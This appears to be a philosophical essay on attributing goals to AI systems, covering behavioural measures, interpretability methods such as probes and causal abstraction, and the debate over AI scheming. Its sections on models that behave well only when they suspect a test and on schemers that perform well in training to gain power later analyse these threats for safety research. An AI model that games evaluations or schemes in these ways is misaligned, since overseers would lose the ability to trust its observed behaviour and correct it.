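- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and is perfectly rational.
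- The planner always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward function is the previous one with its sign reversed. The agent dislikes everything it does, and is perfectly perverse.

To compare them, let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, including the true one, running p on R gives π, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant. A short program can also build each absurd pair from π, so K for each absurd pair is at most K(π) plus another small constant. No sensible pair can therefore be simpler than the absurd ones by more than the sum of the two constants. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little to a pair's length, so "it wants the cheese and usually gets it" is about as simple as "it hates the cheese and plans so badly that it usually gets it". Swapping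 the cheese for the corner in the list of turns was a small case of this.

They add a less formal argument that the true account of a human being is more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number raises what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it raises what they will pay for wine by less. Preferring simpler accounts would then lead us to reject the true one. The whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any pair could have the shortest description.

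A defender of goals can answer part of this. Suppose that the shortest program for π works by planning routes to cheese. Someone who calls the whole program "a planner that ignores its reward" has only relabelled the goal. But this reply does not help with the pair whose signs are reversed. That pair matters in practice because, if the agent became better at planning, it would get more cheese on one account and less on the other. To test this, we would have to improve the planner without changing the reward, so we would already need to be able to tell the two apart.

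Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't get these assumptions from behaviour. The measures described above all contain one. Orseau and colleagues assume that agents usually take a best step, and MacDermott and colleagues assume that success at each level is otherwise as random as possible. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that learns to infer an agent's desires, beliefs and goals from its path, on the assumption that agents follow nearly the shortest route. Dennett builds rationality into the intentional stance from the start, and Davidson builds it into interpretation, so the proof does not refute their views. But it does rule out reading a goal off behaviour with no view of what it is to pursue a goal sensibly.

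### Missing cheese and the grain of a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard challenge the behavioural measures with a series of odd cases. In the first, the mouse's grid contains no cheese. No path is better than any other, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives zero, but zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so in a sense every behaviour is as directed at cheese as it could be. In the second case, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its best behaviour and its random behaviour are the same. The rule that a system has no goal-directedness towards what it can't affect may settle the stone's case. It is less clear how the rule applies when a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, because whether the mouse "affects" the outcome depends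 on how we set up the model.

These cases are less damaging than they look, because they describe tests that would reveal nothing about any mouse. After a zero on such a test, we can put the mouse in a grid with cheese and test it again.

The problem of grain, or how specifically to describe a goal, is harder. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, it may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later, and cream cheese might do as well. For any goal we can state, we can state a slightly more specific one that fits everything the system has done so far. Experiments can settle some questions about which goal a system has, as when Langosco and colleagues offered their agent a yellow gem and a red line. But there are always more such questions, and a system may have no settled response to many of them. It would then be a mistake to insist that it had one of the precise goals all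 along. People's goals are often vague in the same way.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that real agents deal with one another. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the second mouse thinks about the first. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively", and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations than work out the agents' goals, though they do not reject such scores.

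### Whether a relative pattern can be real

The scores clearly depend on a choice of model, since we have to decide which outcomes to measure and which rival hypotheses to consider, but it does not follow that they are subjective. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference, but once we have chosen the road as our frame, we can't choose the speed. Similarly, we chose to describe the maze runs in terms of cheese, but that description saved several hundred bits because of the runs themselves. A description in terms of wall colour would presumably have saved none. Dennett likewise says that patterns visible to other creatures but not to us would still exist.

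The saving can also be surprisingly large. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models had to act without knowing whether something was true. For the most capable models, a single hidden quantity was enough to reconstruct their behaviour across sixteen prompts, with scores above 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers chose to look for something like a belief, but they could easily have found sixteen unrelated habits instead.

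Some philosophers want a stronger kind of realism than compression provides. Millhouse (2021) proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should translate its physical states into the pattern's terms. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, impose a related condition on beliefs. If we interpret a system's present state as a certain belief, we must interpret its next state as the belief a rational agent would form from the same input. An interpretation can fail this test regardless of the observer's preferences. The condition constrains beliefs more than goals, though, because Biehl and Virgo do not assume that a goal has any physical realisation. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops similar mathematics but treats goals and beliefs as an optional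 perspective on the system, not an inherent property of it, so the formal work does not by itself establish realism.

Simon McGregor and Ron Chrisley have argued from physics that some systems call for descriptions of this kind. Sometimes the best way to predict what a thing will do next is to start from where it will end up. If we know that the maze policy will reach the cheese, we can work backwards to its next few moves. But physical influences travel locally, so the cheese can't act directly on the policy from across the maze. Something nearer must stand in for the cheese, and that stand-in can be wrong. If an engineer fed the network an old picture, the policy would presumably head for where the cheese used to be. To predict its moves then, we would have to mention something like a false belief as well as a goal. The argument explains why beliefs and goals come as a pair, and why the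 pair is useful for describing systems made of ordinary matter. It gives no way to choose between pairs when several fit.

### Systems that suspect a test

All of these measures assume that a system's behaviour under observation is a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. Even without deception, such a sample can show only a limited amount. Arghal and colleagues report that *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot and colleagues, 2025) proves that any gap between the world and the system's internal model of it limits what we can infer about its goals, as do changes in conditions. The problem is worse if the system can recognise a test. It might then behave well because it has the goal its developers intended, or because it has another goal and expects good behaviour in tests to serve it.

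Language models sometimes write, in the middle of a task, that they may be in a test. Such suspicion can weaken the evidence that tests provide about a model's goals. Suppose a system with a bad goal behaves well whenever it suspects a test and half the time otherwise. If it never suspected a test, it would behave well in all ten of ten tests about once in a thousand attempts, so ten clean results would be strong evidence against the bad goal. If it suspected a test 95% of the time, it would behave well in 97.5% of tests and in all ten about 78% of the time. A well-meaning system would also behave well in all ten, so the clean results would be almost no evidence against the bad goal.

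A remark of this kind is not evidence that the model has a bad goal, because a well-meaning model would notice the same clues. A model may also consider that it is in a test without believing it. The apple-picker example raised the same problem, with a belief about fruit instead of a belief about being tested. In the maze, researchers could separate the goals by moving the cheese, because the policy could not tell that it was being tested. That is harder with a model that looks for signs of a test, because each new experiment gives it new signs to find.

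## Looking for goals inside networks

When a system's behaviour fits more than one goal, researchers can also look at the numbers inside the network. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, includes a search for goals. Suppose someone found a pattern of activations that occurs whenever a chatbot is trying to please its user and at no other time. The finding would link a goal term to a lower-level description, as a bridge law does, although it might hold only for that chatbot.

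### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, the kind of classifier that Rajcic and Søgaard trained on raw weights. Researchers more often train probes on activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations in one layer and label each recording with the fact they are studying. The probe then learns to predict the label from the activations alone. If it also succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about that fact.

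Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe a well-known example. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no information about the board or the rules, and it learned to produce legal moves. They could then use probes on its activations to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

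A probe's results depend on the labels researchers choose. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that researchers get very different results in Othello if they label the squares by whose turn it is ("mine" and "yours") rather than by colour. They also discuss probes for whether a model treats a sentence as true, one of which worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones, so it had found something that accompanies truth only in some sentences. Later probes did better, but "true" often goes together with "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts", and a probe that fits one of these labels may fit the others about as well.

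Goals are harder to label. To label a recording "wants cheese", we must already know that the network wanted cheese on that run. In many networks, the goal may also never change. If the maze policy always seeks the cheese, there are no recordings of the same network without that goal to train a probe on. A probe could easily find the location of the cheese, which changes from maze to maze, but this wouldn't show that the network wants cheese, because a network that avoided cheese would need to register the location too. A constant goal would have to lie in the weights, in the way the later layers use the location.

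Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoided labelling goals by hand. They generated policies by methods that should make them more or less goal-directed. With the least demanding method, they chose a policy completely at random. With a more demanding one, they chose a random reward and then a policy that was nearly the best at earning it. With the most demanding one, only a few situations carried any reward, so a good policy had to take account of distant results. They then compared two methods at a time and scored each policy π by

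G(π) = P(π | more demanding method) / P(π | less demanding method)

A classifier estimated this ratio by learning to tell which method had produced a policy.

For language models, the researchers used a stand-in for sparse rewards: they varied how many word fragments in each text the model learned from. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems, using one fragment per text for some copies, ten for others and all of them for the rest. They then trained a classifier on activations from the one-fragment and all-fragment copies and tested it on copies that had learned from a different set of problems. The classifier separated the two kinds, with an accuracy of over 70% for the all-fragment copies, and placed the ten-fragment copies in between.

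The classifier had evidently detected something about how the copies learned, but learning from few fragments is very different from having a goal. In another experiment, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on policies for a simple taxi game, then altered 70 to 80 of the actions in working policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers still rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

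### Changing the activations

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, and the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe how the network's behavior changes.

Mini and colleagues tested the eleven cheese channels of the maze network by replacing their activations in one maze with activations from another. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases. When it was in a different place, the move changed in 40%. The 40% figure is low partly because the same move can be right for two different locations, and partly because the policy does not always respond to real cheese either. The 11% figure suggests that the channels also weakly influence the move in ways unrelated to the cheese's location.

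They then removed the cheese and tried to send the policy to each square of the maze by editing the activation for that square. They measured success by the average probability, per step, of moving straight towards the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. This is only partial control, since at 0.695 per step the policy would complete a ten-step path without a wasted move about one time in forty. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

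Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. That is right if the network's goal is to reach a certain square, because the edit changes which square it heads for. But if its goal is to reach the cheese, the edit does not change the goal and instead gives the network something like a false belief about where the cheese is. The experiment fits both descriptions. To choose between them, we would need to find one part of the network that registers where the cheese is and another that determines how the network responds, then change each without changing the other.

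### Mapping a network onto a simpler model

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of what it would take to find such parts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops it as a foundation for interpretability. Researchers start with a simple model of how the network might work, whose variables have names that people understand, and then look for a map from the network's activations to those variables. The map has to give the right values both when the network runs normally and when someone interferes with it.

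A toy example shows how this works. A tiny network controls a mouse in a corridor, with cheese at one end. The mouse goes towards the cheese when it is hungry and away from it when it is full. One input, *side*, is 1 if the cheese is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The other, *hunger*, is 1 if the mouse is hungry and −1 if it is full. In the middle of the network are two units:

u = (side + hunger) / 2

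v = (side − hunger) / 2

The output is |u| − |v|, where the bars mean that we ignore any minus sign. The mouse goes right if the output is 1 and left if it is −1.

Our simple model also has two variables in the middle. B is the side on which the mouse registers the cheese, and G is its goal, which is 1 for approaching the cheese and −1 for avoiding it. The move is B × G. The map from the network to the model is B = u + v and G = u − v.

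| Cheese | Mouse | u | v | B = u + v | G = u − v | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Hungry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| Right | Full | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Left |
| Left | Hungry | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Left |
| Left | Full | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Right |

The difference between the two units represents the goal, and neither unit represents it alone. In the second and third rows u is 0, although the mouse has a different goal in each. A researcher who examined the units one at a time could easily miss the goal.

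Now suppose the mouse is hungry, the cheese is on the right, and we want to give the mouse the opposite goal without changing where it registers the cheese. In the simple model, we set G to −1 and leave B at 1. The move is then 1 × −1 = −1, so the model predicts the mouse will go left. In the network, u + v must equal 1 and u − v must equal −1, so we set u to 0 and v to 1. The output is 0 − 1 = −1, and the mouse goes left.

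So we get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model. In symbols,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network and H is the simple model. Lᵢ is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the model. "Run" computes all the values, and τ translates the network's values into the model's. If the equation holds for every intervention the map covers, the simple model is an abstraction of the network. Some changes to the network have no translation. For example, if we set v to 1 and leave u at 1, B is 2 and G is 0, values that have no meaning in the model.

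Real networks seldom fit a simple model exactly, so researchers measure how closely they fit. They run the network on one input, copy the activations from the part that is supposed to hold one variable, and insert them into a run on another input. They then check whether the output matches the simple model's prediction. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the proportion of correct predictions measures the degree of abstraction. Mini and colleagues used the same kind of swap when they inserted activations from another maze.

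Researchers have found maps of this kind in trained networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that is given two pairs of objects and must detect when either both pairs match or neither does. The obvious method is to check each pair for a match and compare the two results. Researchers found these intermediate results in weighted sums of units, much like u + v and u − v in the mouse, but they looked for separate groups of units that held the results and found none.

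### A bridge for one network

The equation G = u − v does much of what Nagel wanted from a bridge law. It connects a goal term with terms of a lower-level description, in both directions. With the matching equation for B, it lets us derive a small law about goals from the network's arithmetic: a mouse with the goal of approaching the cheese goes right if it registers the cheese on the right. It also separates the goal from the representation, so we can reverse the mouse's goal without changing where it registers the cheese.

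But the equation falls short of a law because it covers only one set of weights. If we trained the mouse network again from a different starting point, the goal might be 3u + v or a sum over ten other units. Even Kim's local reductions were supposed to hold for a whole species. Further training could also break the link in the original network. The bridge also connects one mathematical model with another, because we must describe a physical object as a system of causes and effects before we can ask what it implements, as Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise. This is easy for a computer chip because its designers have already written the description.

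The map also leaves open what the goal is. If we reverse both signs, so that B = −(u + v) and G = −(u − v), the product B × G is unchanged and every intervention still gives the right result. Yet on this map, a hungry mouse has the goal of *avoiding* the cheese and always registers the cheese on the wrong side. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, which fits the network's internals as well as it fits the behaviour.

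Most people would reject the second map because it makes the mouse wrong about the cheese every time. That is a good reason, but it depends on a view about what counts as registering something correctly. Selection could also support rejecting the map if training had kept state B because it matched the side the cheese was on. The map shows how the parts of the network work together, but we still need a standard of success to say which part is a goal and what it is a goal for.

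### Maps that fit anything

If researchers can choose any map they like, they may find a goal they put there themselves. Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes Hilary Putnam's claim that every ordinary physical system goes through the states of every simple automaton, and John Searle's claim that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description.

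Suppose that a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different states, and that a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we define "A" as the rock's first or third state and "B" as its second or fourth, then the rock has run the program under that description.

The usual reply is that the map must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a device that multiplies. The device must be able to give the right answer for other numbers, not just have one run that we can interpret as 3 × 3 = 9. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly treats implementation as a fact about how changes to a system's parts would affect its later states. Our map of the rock gives no reason to think the rock would have behaved like the program if it had started in a different state.

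Causal abstraction is a precise version of this reply, since the map must survive interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that even this is not enough. If the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm fits any network that solves the same task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
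- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Sutter and colleagues think real networks come close enough to meeting these conditions. Roughly, the theorem works because the activations in each layer still identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to look up what the algorithm would do with that input and select activations that produce the same result, so the algorithm's variables need not correspond to anything the network was using.

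Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an inner variable that records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones had learned the task. With complicated maps, they could align the algorithm with models of every size, though less well with the smaller trained ones. The fit was perfect for untrained models, whose weights were random.

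This is a serious problem for the search for goals, because we looked inside the network to choose among several goals that fitted its behaviour. If a cheese-seeking algorithm and a corner-seeking one both produce the network's actual moves, including its lapses, and the theorem's conditions hold, there is a map for each. Without limits on which maps are allowed, we would learn nothing from looking inside that we could not have learned from behaviour.

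### Restricting the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks hold information, and each suggests a different limit on maps. The strictest view is that information lies in separate groups of units, so a map may only sort units into groups. A looser view is that information lies in weighted sums of units, as in the toy mouse, and most researchers use maps of this kind. The loosest view places no limit on how units combine, so it allows the maps that fit everything.

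In the same experiments, the fit of maps based on weighted sums roughly tracked what the model could do. They fitted well only once the model had learned the task, whereas complicated maps fitted from the start. This favours the simpler maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Weighted sums may also miss information that a network stores. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, for example, store them in a way that no weighted sum can recover.

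The extent to which individual units have their own meanings therefore matters to the search for goals, even though a goal need not be in a single unit. If most units had one meaning each, researchers would have few maps to choose from and little freedom to adjust them. The more meanings are spread across units, the more combinations researchers have to consider, and the more likely it is that one fits by accident.

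A second remedy is to test the map on cases that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names, it failed on sentences with another. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited examples or that a map they find will work on new ones.

Geiger, Harding and Icard base their answer on this point. They accept that a network implements every algorithm for which there is a map, however strange, because the map would in principle let someone control the network. But they say that not every such claim explains much. We usually want to understand more than the behaviour we have already recorded, including what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and we think she does it by judging each pair and comparing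 the judgements. We should then expect her to manage pairs of arrows too. A map that works only for shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this.

Nagel made a similar demand of bridge laws. For goals, the test would be to find a map using mazes with the cheese in some places, then use it to predict what happens when the cheese is elsewhere, the maze is larger, or training continues. A map that passed should count as a discovery about the network, even if many others could be constructed to fit the original data.

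A model can also fit a network's behavior too closely. Suppose a simple model, in which the network seeks cheese, correctly predicts 97% of its moves. A more complicated model can always predict the other 3% as well, by adding that the network seeks something else in those mazes, but under that model the network never makes a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise this problem for representations, which must be capable of being wrong. They suggest that we may have to prefer a simpler map that fits less accurately, either because it may predict more in new cases or because the larger system may treat the exceptions as errors and tend to correct them. The second reason is especially useful for goals, because when a system corrects its own departures from a target, that is evidence of a standard that does not come from the observer.

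### From representations to desires

Even with a good map, researchers might find something less than a desire. Some philosophers want to use interpretability to discover what language models believe, desire and intend. Friedman and Duede call this programme propositional interpretability and associate it with David Chalmers and with Goldstein and Levinstein. On the representationalist version, to have a desire is to have an internal state that plays the right role. A researcher lists the features of that role and checks whether a state in the network has them.

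Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions that philosophers have set for a state to count as a representation. The state must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in reasoning of a familiar kind, share the structure of what it represents, and result from selection. They argue that language models have states that meet all five. They are much less confident that the models have desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. The models' behaviour in games suggests that they may have such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein judge the evidence inconclusive.

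Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence could not settle the matter without much more evidence about behaviour. Their clearest example is a defence lawyer who accepts, for the purposes of a trial, that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance and belief both guide what someone says, and both have to be fairly consistent. We tell them apart by varying the circumstances, since acceptance changes with what is at stake and belief changes with the evidence. A probe that finds sentences a model treats as true would probably respond to both.

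The same difficulty arises with means and ends. Arghal and colleagues studied a model that sometimes fetched a useless key. A probe might well find a state that accompanies going for the key, but this would not explain why the model went for it. To find out, the researchers would have to change what the model had reason to expect, for example by telling it that there was no door.

The most detailed attempt to match internal states with a role concerns intentions. Friedman and Duede describe work by Williams on two kinds of state in language models, function vectors and output features. When a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as translating words, certain parts of the model respond similarly whatever the words are. Researchers average each part's responses and add the averages together to get a function vector, and inserting it into the model makes the model perform the task. An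 output feature is an internal feature that directly raises or lowers the probability of certain words. Researchers found these features by building a simplified replacement for parts of the model and tracing how the replacement's features affect one another. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, some output features concern the word that will end the line.

Function vectors are a better place to look for goals than the cheese channels because the task changes from one prompt to the next. Researchers can therefore compare the same model with and without a given task, as they could compare the toy mouse when it was hungry and when it was full.

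Williams compares these states with five features that philosophers attribute to intentions:

| Feature of intentions | What Williams finds |
|---|---|
| They have the function of bringing about what they represent. | Plausible for both kinds of state |
| They can have abstract content that many different actions would satisfy. | Met by both |
| They can concern the distant future. | Evidence for content at least ten word fragments ahead |
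| They involve commitment, so they resist reconsideration and exclude rivals. | Doubtful |
| They fit together into larger plans. | Doubtful |

The doubt about commitment comes partly from the couplets. A model that has apparently settled on one rhyming word may still be influenced by another. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan in reserve and carry out the first in a way that leaves the second open. The other word's influence might be a failure of commitment or a sensible precaution. To tell which, we would have to see what the model does when its first choice becomes impossible.

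### Behaviour and internal evidence together

Friedman and Duede propose that researchers begin by studying behaviour in a wide range of contexts. They treat a language model as a participant in conversations and suggest varying its training and standing instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They support the proposal with a case from neuroscience about fish that navigate by weak electric fields. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interference. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produces much narrower signals only after watching fish catch it. Applying these narrower signals revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

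The example shows that what researchers find inside a system depends on the situations in which they examine it. It doesn't show that behaviour is always the better evidence. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and more behavioural tests may then add little. Examining an internal state could help in such cases. Suppose researchers had identified a state that accompanies seeking the user's approval in hundreds of ordinary conversations, and that changing this state changed the behaviour. They could then look for it during a test in which good behaviour had two possible explanations. They would also need evidence that the state plays the same role in the test as elsewhere.

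Cappelen and Dever make a more radical objection, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states. According to Friedman and Duede, the argument involves a hypothetical module that constrains what a brain does without directly taking part in its neural circuits. Scientists who looked only at the firing of neurons would never find the module, even though they would need it to explain behaviour. This is a fair warning against studying too small a part of a system. But if the module affects behaviour, it must affect some neurons, and sufficiently thorough experiments should reveal that effect. In an artificial network, the weights, the inputs and any random choices fix every output, so no such module could exist outside them.

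A failed search for goals inside a system would not prove that it has none. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If its goal depends partly on its surroundings or its history, researchers could map every internal state and find only "yellow". Rajcic and Søgaard also cite an experiment in which El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in mouse brains that track the animal's progress through a task. A mouse might reach its goal by following the stages these cells track, as a cook can follow a recipe without picturing the finished dish. A researcher who searched this mouse's brain for a representation of the cheese might find none, even though the mouse reliably reached it.

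## What the dispute changes in arguments about AI scheming

Safety researchers call it scheming when an AI behaves well only because it expects this to help it get something else later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that understands its training and performs well in it to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train an AI on varied, lengthy tasks, and the AI is somewhat more capable than people, aware of its situation and coherently goal-directed.

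Scheming is defined by why an AI behaves well, so two AIs could give the same helpful answers throughout training even if only one of them is a schemer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that researchers have not specified what they would have to observe before calling something scheming. An AI that deceives people because it is following instructions could still do harm, but it would be much less worrying than one that forms malign goals of its own. To tell these cases apart, we need some view of what it is for an AI to have a goal.

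### The counting argument

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its behaviour. Carlsmith points out that an AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as getting the coins, something that nearly always comes with the coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over the long run and calculates that doing well now will give it the power to get them. So there seem to be far more possible schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that would do well in training. By this argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

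Carlsmith does not rely on this strict version. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but factories still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Similarly, suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal (an invented figure). If each step of training could halve the possibilities, a hundred steps would overcome the difference, and a large training run may have a million. Carlsmith is persuaded by a "hazy" version instead. There are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids them all. Carlsmith admits that this is informal and unprincipled, but thinks that something like it lies behind several other arguments for expecting schemers.

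Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. Researchers trained a network on 992 sums of two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible answers. A function that gets the 992 sums right can give any answers to the other 99,999,008, so nearly all such functions get almost every new sum wrong. If counting functions were a good guide to what a network learns, the network would have failed on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalise.

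They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we list the faces of a die, the chance of a six is one in six, but if we list only "six" and "not six", it is one in two.

### Why goals come into it

The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to defend the principle of indifference by restricting it to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. This suggests how someone who believes the counting argument could escape the parody. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, perhaps we can spread our probability evenly over goals but not over functions from inputs to outputs.

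This escape requires what Belrose and Pope call goal realism, the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental. They prefer goal reductionism, on which talk of goals is only a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. They write that "the behaviors come first, and goal-attribution happens later". On their account, an AI learns many heuristics that each apply in certain situations, and people may then sum these up by ascribing a goal to the AI.

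Even if goals do explain behaviour, that doesn't justify treating each possible goal as equally likely. Huemer's rule is that if X explains Y, we must derive the probabilities for Y from those for X, or from something more basic still. The training data, the architecture and the starting weights explain which goal a network acquires, so the probabilities for goals must come from these. If nine in ten sets of starting weights led to one goal and the rest to another, the probabilities would be 90% and 10%, not 50% each. A person can therefore believe that goals are real causes of behaviour and still refuse to estimate the probability of scheming by counting goals.

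Belrose later said that the attack on goal realism was only a fallback, meant for readers who still accepted a restricted form of the principle of indifference. If the principle is invalid, the counting argument fails whether or not goal realism is true. The arguments against goal realism are still worth testing, because people also use them to claim that AI systems have no real goals.

### The goal slot

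Some discussions of scheming treat an AI as a general-purpose planner that can pursue any goal, with the goal stored separately. If training sets that goal to making paperclips, the AI starts planning how to make them, and nothing else about it has to change.

Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a fully general engine that could serve any goal. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that such an engine is inefficient because the network would have to keep information useful only for goals it doesn't have, and it could not take shortcuts suited to the goal it does have. They add that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling separately trained modules.

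A general engine does have a drawback, but how much it matters depends on the tasks. A network that only solves mazes doesn't need one, whereas an assistant that has to book flights and write programs for anyone who asks may well need one. The point about modules applies to how engineers train a network, so the trained network could still have separate modules. One commenter on the essay observed that evolution worked on whole organisms, and they ended up with separate parts anyway.

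Carlsmith described the slot without assuming that AIs will have one. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a section of the same report, he contrasts it with a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, with no firm line between goals, beliefs and abilities. People seem to be somewhere in between. They can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, but they can also reach for a cookie without having decided to.

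If AIs are messy, with their values and abilities mixed together, scheming may be harder. Carlsmith imagines two men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down however hard he tries. A messy schemer might likewise do worse in training than an AI that cared about the tasks, and training would then tend to select against it. A schemer also has to keep its good behaviour conditional on calculating that it serves its goals, and be ready to stop when it no longer does. Ordinary good performance may not require such deliberate calculation. Carlsmith doesn't infer that messy AIs would be safe, since people are messy and some of them seek power.

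Whether a network has a goal slot is therefore a question about its structure, and experiments could help answer it. But a goal can be real without a slot. A woman's ambition to become a surgeon may be thoroughly mixed up with her tastes and habits and can still explain why she applied to medical school.

### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope argue that even if an AI contains an explicit score and searches for plans that improve it, the score need not be the system's goal. They imagine a hospital's planning system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

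The system's behavior depends on the language model, the classifier, and how many plans it considers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 proposals is an absurd plan to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, and that the classifier rates such plans as the safest. With ten proposals per request, the system will choose an absurd plan about once in a thousand requests. With 100,000 proposals and the same language model and classifier, it will almost always choose one.

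Belrose and Pope add that more searching would not make this system scheme. The classifier responds to features that distinguished risky plans from safe ones in the past, and a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers doesn't have unusually many of the features that marked safe plans. They think that calling part of a network an "objective" tempts people to imagine that the whole system wants whatever that part measures.

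They are right about that temptation, but the example is at least as much of a problem for goal reductionism. Someone who had watched the system choose among ten proposals would have seen a long series of sensible operations and could easily have dismissed the very few exceptions as noise. We can predict what will happen with 100,000 proposals because we know what is inside the system.

The planner also doesn't represent every kind of inner search. Its classifier compares plans with old cases and does not predict what would happen if staff carried them out. An AI that chose actions by predicting their consequences might discover that blackmail was useful. Belrose and Pope accept that a real system would be more complicated, but expect it to have the same core dynamics. This prediction about how learned systems work doesn't follow from a theory of what goals are.

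### Frogs and evolution

Belrose and Pope also call goal realism anti-Darwinian, because it led Fodor to attack the theory of natural selection. Fodor thought selection could not settle whether a frog aims at flies or at black dots. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, they reply that Fodor was wrong to assume the frog has one exact inner goal. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to encounter.

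Realism leads to Fodor's conclusion only if a real goal must be perfectly precise. Millikan and Neander both accept natural selection and use it to explain what the frog's state is about. They disagree about the answer, and perhaps there is no exact answer, but the goal could still be real, just as a mountain is real without having an exact edge.

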